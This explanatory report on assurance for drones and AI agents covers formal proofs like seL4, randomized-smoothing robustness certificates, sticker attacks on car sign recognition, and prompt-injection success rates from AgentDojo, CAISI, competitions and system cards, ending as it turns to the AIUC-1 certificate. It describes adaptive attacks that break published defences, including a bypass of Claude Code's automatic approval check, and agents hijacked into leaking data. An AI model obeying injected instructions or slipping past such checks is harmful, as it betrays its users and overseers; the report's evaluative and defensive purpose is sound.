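According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and the team spent another nine improving its methods and tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a proof for the helicopter's original mission software would have taken about 96 person-years.

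Other projects took less work. The CompCert compiler took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof together, partly because it is easier to state what a correct compiler does. Facebook's tool INFER uses a much lighter method and checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, but it rules out only a few kinds of error. A supplier who advertises "formally verified" software could mean a proof like CompCert's or a check like INFER's, so the buyer has to ask which property the supplier proved.

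The seL4 developers argue that their approach can cost less than traditional testing for high-assurance systems, since engineers verify the kernel once and reuse it. But engineers have to update the proof when the code changes, and few people can do that work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

Fisher recounts in *Formal Methods at Scale* that, after HACMS, a US defence act directed the Department of Defense to study the programme's methods. DARPA's next programme in this area, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, developed tools for designing such protection into systems from the start. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software developers maintain proofs as their code changes.

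AI systems could reduce the cost further, because language models can now write proofs for proof assistants. This use of a language model is safer than most because the checker rejects faulty steps, whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without weakening the final result. But the checker doesn't test whether the specification describes what the buyer wants. If the drone's specified speed limit allowed it to fly backwards at 500 metres per second, the checker would still accept an AI-written proof that the drone obeys the limit, and a person would have to notice the error.

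## Certified robustness of image recognition: a guarantee with a radius

The proofs about the helicopter's software needed a precise specification, but a neural network that learns from examples to spot obstacles on a landing pad has none. Aviation already has plans for such networks. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists detecting obstacles on drones' delivery pads and spotting other aircraft among the uses of AI. Engineers can still specify a narrower property: if the network classifies an image correctly, a small change to the image should not change the answer.

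Ordinary networks lack this property. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an attacker can usually find such an alteration for an image the network classifies correctly. Encryption and isolation don't help against this attack, because the camera, the computer and the program all work as designed.

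### The size of a change

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 to 1, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 such values. Perturbation size measures how far an attacker has moved this list from the original. Researchers mostly use one of two measures:

- The Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
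- The maximum size is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker changes 100 values by 0.1 each, the Euclidean size is 1 and the maximum size is 0.1.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after testers have attacked each image with changes up to a stated size. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a mathematical guarantee that no change up to that size alters the answer. For the same network and size, the share of images that the network would classify correctly under every such change lies between the two figures. Robust accuracy can be too high because testers may overlook an attack that works, and certified accuracy can be too low because most methods sometimes fail to find a guarantee that exists.

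### How noise produces a guarantee

The most direct approach would be to prove the property for the network itself, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact proofs had not got beyond moderate-sized networks. Their method, randomized smoothing, avoids the problem by adding random noise to the image and letting the network vote. It works with a network of any size or design:

1. Make many copies of the image. To each value in each copy, add a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
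2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common answer. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower limit on the probability that the network gives the winning answer for a noisy copy.
4. Suppose an attacker now changes the image by a Euclidean size s. The noisy copies form the same cloud as before, but its centre has moved by s.
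5. Assume the worst about the network, namely that all its wrong answers lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then flat and at right angles to the attacker's change.
6. For this worst network, the probability of the winning answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
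7. The answer keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which is the case whenever s is smaller than R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could reduce the majority from 99% to no lower than 63%, so the answer would stay the same.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to estimate p. If about 99,100 of those give that answer, a tester can claim that p is at least 0.99, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this chance makes the method unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. For a drone, the size of the radius is a more serious limitation.

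### What fits inside the radius

A change of size 1.16, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, alters each value by about 0.003. This is less than one of the 256 steps in which most image files store each value, so no person would notice it.

A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5 makes a change of size 0.5 · √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the radius. If colour values change by that much, the guarantee covers changes to only one pixel.

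More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides the picture. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, a tester can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. To cover the sticker, σ would have to be about 11, so the typical noise on each pixel would be about eleven times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They certified a sample of 500 images and chose the best noise level for each radius.

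| Certified radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

These percentages don't apply to a drone that only has to tell a clear landing pad from a blocked one, because that task is easier. They do show that a larger certified radius comes with more mistakes on images that no one has tampered with.

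Certified accuracy is also an average over test images, while each guarantee applies to only one image. The drone would need to certify its image of the pad in flight to have a guarantee for that landing. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A vote among only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it doesn't provide a radius. A supplier might leave out the voting and install the plain network, but the certificate doesn't apply to that network.

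The voting procedure gives no answer if the vote is too close, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force this with a change slightly smaller than R. A drone that won't land without an answer would then hover over a clear pad until its battery ran low.

### Certified and tested robustness in 2025 and 2026

According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), smoothing is still the leading method for large networks and usually uses tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. Most methods that analyse the network itself still handle only models much smaller than those used in practice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed. That speedup would cut 110 seconds to about 11, which is still too long for a moving vehicle, though newer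 processors would shorten it further.

*LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. If the winning answer's lead over the runner-up can shrink by at most 1 for every unit of change to the image, a lead of 0.8 guarantees a radius of 0.8. The guarantee does not depend on chance and needs no noisy copies, but engineers have to design the network for it. *LipNeXt* aims to extend the approach to networks with a billion parameters. As with smoothing, the guarantee covers only changes within the radius, so a buyer still has to ask which attacks fall inside it. *Position* (2025) states in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

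RobustBench is a public leaderboard for tested robustness. It scores every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in the leaderboard's main category, all published between 2018 and 2024. They classify CIFAR-10 images (32 by 32 pixels, ten categories), and the attacker may change every value in an image by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. On a 224 by 224 image, the same limit would allow a change with a Euclidean size of 12, ten times the radius in the worked example. A tested score can therefore cover much larger changes than a certificate, but it does not rule out attacks that nobody tried.

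*Auto-ART* (2026) lists scores from March 2026. One network classified 88.74% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 66.10% under attack, so the attacks succeeded on about a quarter of the pictures it had got right. Another scored 93.69% and 63.89%. RobustBench ranks the first network higher because it ranks by accuracy under attack. But if every mistake does equal harm, the second makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers alter more than 69% of the pictures. The first is the better choice only if attacks are that common or if mistakes under attack do far more damage, as they may when the attacker chooses the moment.

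The scores are easier to reproduce than Common Criteria points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) retested several networks with a quarter of the pictures and a reduced set of attacks, and its results were only about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. But the scores depend heavily on which kind of change is permitted. In *Auto-ART*'s tests of ten networks, they were on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst case across several measures of the change's size.

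### Why earlier defences failed

RobustBench tests every network with the same strong attacks because developers' own tests had proved unreliable. Cohen and colleagues write that many proposed defences seemed to work against known attacks, but stronger attackers later broke most of them. They cite 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on "obfuscated gradients", which explains one way this happens.

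Many attacks use the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each input value. The attacker repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the most damaging direction. A defence that rounds the input values can make the gradient useless, because most tiny changes then have no effect. The attack fails and the developers report high robust accuracy, although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then take a step in the damaging direction that is large enough to change the rounded values. The robust accuracy measured with this attack is much lower, even though the network is the same.

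This is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, and defences for language models have the same problem. AutoAttack includes an attack that works without gradients, which helps, but a fixed set of attacks can't cover every new defence. *Auto-ART* includes a check for defences that hide the gradient. The check detected 11 of 12 known cases, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

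A valid certificate can't fail in this way, because it covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has thought of. Buyers of drones or vans still have a problem, because attackers on the street use stickers and posters, which may change the image by more than the radius allows.

### Doctored signs and cars on sale

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has less control than one who edits an image file. The sticker has to work from changing distances and angles, and the attacker usually doesn't know the car's network. She can try a transfer attack, in which she designs the sticker against a public network and hopes that it also makes the car's network misread the sign.

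*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial system and found that altered signs deceived it consistently in real driving conditions. For years, the few tests on commercial cars each involved a single model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tested four cars from different leading brands in the US, all from model year 2023 or 2024. The results were presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

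The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the network, and designed each against two public networks. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, and recorded whether the car displayed the sign correctly. They tested each combination three times. All cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

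| Car | Sign | Stored the sign after it disappeared | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. The attacks also ranked differently on the cars than in the laboratory. The attack with the best reported score, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the worst, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

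The low average across the 30 combinations understates the risk to owners of Car 2, because an attacker can rent the same model, try all six stickers on a stop sign and use one that works. The relevant figure is therefore the success rate of the best attack on that car, which was three runs out of three. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 100% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, an attack that failed in all three runs could still succeed in up to 63% of attempts.

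Wang and colleagues listed five models but, to protect the manufacturers, didn't disclose which four they had tested or which one was Car 2. They informed Car 2's manufacturer, but buyers can't find out which car to avoid. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

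### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is a major reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position. An attacker can make such a car react to a fake sign by deceiving the network once, but to hide a real sign she has to deceive it at every moment until the car passes.

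Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the car needs one second to store it, and an attack has a 50% chance of success in each second. If the seconds are independent, the chance of hiding a real sign in all five seconds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of making a fake sign appear in at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The usual laboratory score averages over all camera frames and gives 50% in both cases.

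Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics and recalculated the success rates of the published attacks, this time assuming that the attacker knows the network. The average success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. That attack almost always worked beyond 20 metres but worked only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have recognised and stored the sign. Another paper proposed both a hiding attack and fake signs. The hiding attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while that of the fake signs reached 87.6%.

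Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Car 1 had none and still resisted all six attacks, while the only car that the stickers fooled did have memory. The formula also assumes that the seconds are independent, which is doubtful, because a sticker that fools a network in one second will probably fool it in the next. The true rate for hiding attacks could therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

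The laboratory scores exaggerated the danger of hidden signs for most of the tested cars but understated it for Car 2's recognition of stop signs. The usual scores probably understate the danger of fake signs, but the evidence comes from calculations with public networks, since the tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs. The study recorded what the dashboard displayed, so it doesn't show whether a self-driving van with a map and other sensors would have driven through the junction. Before buying, the pharmacy chain should ask for tests on the complete van, with both kinds of attack and results for each sign.

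### What standards and aviation authorities ask for

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) explains how to select and use formal methods, whose result can be a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive". Part 3 covers statistical methods and had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO.

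These documents explain how to assess robustness but leave the supplier to decide how much is enough. A drone maker could follow a sound method and still report a guarantee that covers only changes far smaller than any sticker. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) doubts that Part 3 alone can give enough detail for such different uses, and warns that overly general guidance leaves providers to interpret it arbitrarily. A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, *prEN 18282*, calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples "where appropriate".

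In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants questions such as how they verify robustness and how they will detect cyber threats and declining performance after deployment. The paper sets no minimum radius or accuracy. The amount of evidence it asks for depends on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system without checking its output.

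EASA's detailed specifications are still a proposal, published in November 2025. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation. EASA also commissioned a research project on machine learning to find practical ways of showing compliance. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) describes how the project aligned the agency's terms for robustness with ISO/IEC 24029.

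Industry is writing its own guidelines, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, the two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish them in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

Clear rules may take longer to arrive for the pharmacy chain's drone than for a cockpit assistant. EASA's first proposal mainly covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. A drone that decides for itself whether a pad is clear probably belongs to the next level, "advanced automation", in which people have little or no part in real time. EASA (2026) covers that level in a draft concept paper, on which it accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

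## Attack success rates for AI agents

An attacker can fool an AI agent just by writing a sentence and getting the agent to read it, whereas fooling a drone's camera requires printing a sticker and putting it where the camera will see it. The usual measure of resistance to such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches her goal.

### One line in an e-mail

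Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to handle its e-mail, and an employee asks it to summarise a message from a supplier. As a joke, the supplier has added a line under the price list telling anyone who summarises the message to end with the word "pineapple". The agent writes an accurate summary that ends with "pineapple". This is a prompt injection, because the agent followed an instruction in text that the employee had only asked it to summarise.

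AI agents are vulnerable to hijacking because of the way they receive input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine their developer's instructions and the material for the task into a single input. The model then has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

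An agent that can open files and send e-mails might follow a malicious instruction and forward customers' prescriptions to a stranger. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw of this kind that could leak data without any action by the user. Testers call it direct injection when the agent's own user tries to override the developer's rules, and indirect injection when the instruction is in an e-mail, a web page or a file. A company with such an agent has more to fear from indirect injection, since anyone can send it an e-mail.

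The methods that worked for the helicopter and the landing pad are hard to apply to AI agents. Nobody has a mathematical specification of which sentences an agent should obey, so engineers can't prove that it obeys only those. A certified radius doesn't help much either, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But a tester can send an agent thousands of prompt injections overnight and count how many work. The resulting percentage looks easy to compare, and some certificates rely on such tests.

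### What goes into the percentage

A tester has to make several choices before calculating an attack success rate. For example, *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment from ETH Zurich, gives the agent ordinary tasks, such as summarising unread e-mails, in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat group. It gives the attacker goals, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. Each security test case combines a task with a goal and places the injected instructions where a stranger's text would naturally appear. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

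Measuring the success rate also requires a way to judge whether each attack worked. In AgentDojo, a program inspects the simulated world after the agent has finished and checks, for example, whether the agent sent the e-mail or moved the money. This is more reliable than having another language model judge the result. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when its own user requests it, because an agent that is unable to export a calendar would otherwise look secure against an attack that tries to make it do so.

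The attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. AgentDojo normally counts one try per attack, although a language model can respond differently to the same text each time.

An attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, since an agent that refuses to open any e-mail has an attack success rate of zero. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a second model in front of an agent's tools to check each step, therefore measures both. A defence against attacks can also block ordinary work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter, PromptGuard, that discards any document it flags, along with any data the agent needs from it. Under one attack, an agent using this filter completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

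Ignoring every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, because an agent needs to follow some of them. The pharmacy chain, for example, would want its agent to act on a supplier's "please confirm by Friday". AgentDyn, one of the newer test environments that *StepGuard* uses, deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties.

### Repeated tries

An attacker can send a pharmacy chain's AI agent a hundred e-mails at almost no cost, so the success rate of a single try understates the risk. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100.

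Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, for a model from Anthropic:

| Number of tries | Measured success rate | Rate if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate probably rises more slowly because some test cases are much harder than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per try, but half of the cases have a rate of 2% and the other half resist every attack. After 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded in 87% of the vulnerable half and in none of the rest. That is 43% overall, compared with 63% if every case had a 1% rate. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed in one test case in a hundred and never in the others, the rate stays at 1% however often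 the attacker tries.

For the same reason, repeating one trick in different words adds little. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which two automatic attack tools targeted the same small model across 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tested both versions against three attacks not used in the training. Against the most successful of these, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one failed in 11. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, though the pattern appeared in three of four setups. A supplier that reports testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks may have used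 only a handful of different ones.

The formula overstates the danger from a tool that repeats itself, but it may understate the danger from a person who learns. It gives her eleventh e-mail the same chance of success as her first, even though she may have read the agent's replies to the first ten. The same researchers developed a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks got past agents trained this way less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were weak spots.

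### From fixed attacks to determined attackers

CAISI measured how much an attacker's preparation matters. In January 2025, it published tests of an agent that ran on an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel agency and chat group environments, which they were not designed for. The model was the same in both tests, so a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

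CAISI also tested five attacker goals, repeating each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every goal had a 57% success rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, the second figure would have been practically 100%, so attacks must have succeeded far more often for some goals than for others. The goals also differed in potential harm, from sending an innocuous e-mail to running a malicious program. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each goal separately. The pharmacy chain may worry more about a theft of all the user's files that succeeds one time in twenty than about a pointless e-mail that is sent every time.

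Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused over 62,000 violations of the models' rules. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The overall average was 12.7%, although 62,000 out of 1.8 million is 3.4%. The two rates are presumably based on different units, for instance conversations and messages, and readers can't tell which from the phrase "attack success rate". When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, they reached a success rate of nearly 100% against most models within ten queries.

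In a later competition on indirect injection, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants broke every model at least once. The table above shows a higher rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% for a single attempt, but that benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, while the competition counted every attempt, including ideas that failed.

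CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more secure. It also reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way around.

The average success rate also depends on who takes part. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for a contest in November 2026, one of a series that collects both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers broke a model, but together they did so 157,308 times, or about 133 times each. The published average of 2.8% per attempt mixes these people, whom a buyer has to worry about, with the majority who never succeeded.

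*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 previously published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks devised by automatic search and by people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Defences for image recognition had failed in the same way.

An attack success rate of zero can be just as unreliable when it comes from an outside tester. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automatic check replaces the user's approval. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack on that mode that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small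 number of tries. With no successes in the commissioned test, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence would be about 0.4% if the 720 runs were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario were nearly identical. Either limit covers only attacks like those in the scenarios, and Rehberger's was different.

### The figures in system cards

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own test and from a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Cross gives the score of a sister model, GPT-6 Sol, on OpenAI's test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Gray Swan results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved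 browser-based prompt injection* reports the results of Anthropic's browser test.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | What the figure means | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Attacks resisted | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Attacks resisted | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
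| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Successful attacks | 0% |

A buyer can't use this table to rank the systems. Astra's 99.79% means that 0.21% of attacks succeeded, but those attacks were different from the ones in Gray Swan's benchmark, where Opus 5 scored 0.2% for a single attempt. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts is 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5.

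Even those two figures come from different cards, which give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cards may have used different attacks, settings or versions of the model. OpenAI notes that its values for older models may come from later versions. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of the GPT-5.6 Sol rate on the same card, and Astra's is about a third. This suggests that Opus 5 resisted the benchmark's attacks better than Astra, but only if the differences between the cards change every model's rate by the same factor.

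Attack success rates can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against the same model also had a 0.5% success rate. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% on the first attempt. By the 200th, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

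Cards also differ in whether they count attempts or scenarios. If one of every 100 attempts succeeds in each scenario, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per scenario. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. The share of environments in which the attacker succeeded at least once must have been at least as high, and was probably much higher.

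Another limitation of OpenAI's own test is that its attacks come from GPT-Red, an automatic red-teaming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it after its latest models had saturated the common tests. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injections, so a score of 99.79% may partly reflect training against the same attack model. Gray Swan's attacks are independent of that training method, but they date from competitions in the first half of 2026, when participants attacked older models. If attacks on weaker models rarely work on more robust ones, as CAISI found, these attacks are a weak test for a model released in September.

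The fairest comparison comes from one tester using the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan's tracker does this and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its results for 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, had a rate of 94.3%. The difference between the two Gemini models is too small to guide a purchase, but the pharmacy chain would have good reason to avoid the Nvidia model unless the chain added strong protection of its own.

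None of these figures is the chance that somebody will hijack the chain's agent, because that chance also depends on how many attackers write to the chain and how hard they try. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's figures aren't the chance of a hijacking either.

### Restricting what untrusted text can do

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Some researchers accept that a language model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and they design the agent to limit the resulting harm. The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two language models.

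1. The first model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the delivery time and creates a calendar entry.
2. The second model reads the e-mail and returns the delivery time. It has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
3. An ordinary piece of software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each action, this software checks a policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending customer data to an address that came out of an e-mail.

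If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the customer list, it has no effect, because the model that chooses the steps never reads it and the model that does read it can't act. This is true for any wording, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how inventive a red team was. The separation between the two models resembles the isolation of the helicopter's camera.

It has a similar gap, because the supplier's e-mail can contain a false delivery time, or cause the second model to return one, and the calendar entry will then be wrong even though the agent followed every rule. Somebody also has to write the policies. If a policy allows too much, data can still leak, and if it allows too little, the agent will ask for permission so often that the employee approves everything without reading it.

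*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than defences that limit the available tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But the loss depends on the mix of tasks. For a request such as "do what the customer asks in her e-mail", the first model can't plan the steps, because they depend on text it isn't allowed to read. A pharmacy would probably want an e-mail agent mainly to deal with customers' requests.

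Retraining the model avoids this drawback. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, the hardened version of one model completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%) before training. But persistent attackers still succeeded against some of the weak spots, and it is unknown how a more inventive attacker would have done. The chain could use a restricted agent for routine work such as delivery times, and a retrained one with human approval for refunds.

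Other designs follow the same principle as CaMeL. Microsoft's FIDES controls the flow of information so that fixed rules, rather than the model's judgement, prevent indirect injection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers multi-agent systems, where an injection can spread from one agent to another. If the chain's stock agent reads a database entry containing an attacker's hidden instruction and passes it on, the ordering agent may treat the instruction as a request from the stock agent. All these designs still rely on the model that plans the steps, so they offer much less protection if that model goes beyond what its user asked.

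## Certificates for AI agents: AIUC-1 and the official alternatives

The pharmacy chain can't easily test an AI agent against thousands of prompt injections itself, so it may look for a supplier whose agent has a certificate. AIUC-1 is a voluntary certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025.

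### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC described the scheme in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response comes with the requirements then in force, which fall into six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another customer |
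| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful answers and answers outside the agent's purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the agent to approved tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyber-attacks |

Each requirement has one or more controls, the specific measures that satisfy it. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. He works for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents and holds the certificate.

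Suppose the chain's agent can pay refunds, a case similar to one AIUC uses as an illustration. The supplier shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that refunds have limits, and that the system records every tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent do something unauthorised.

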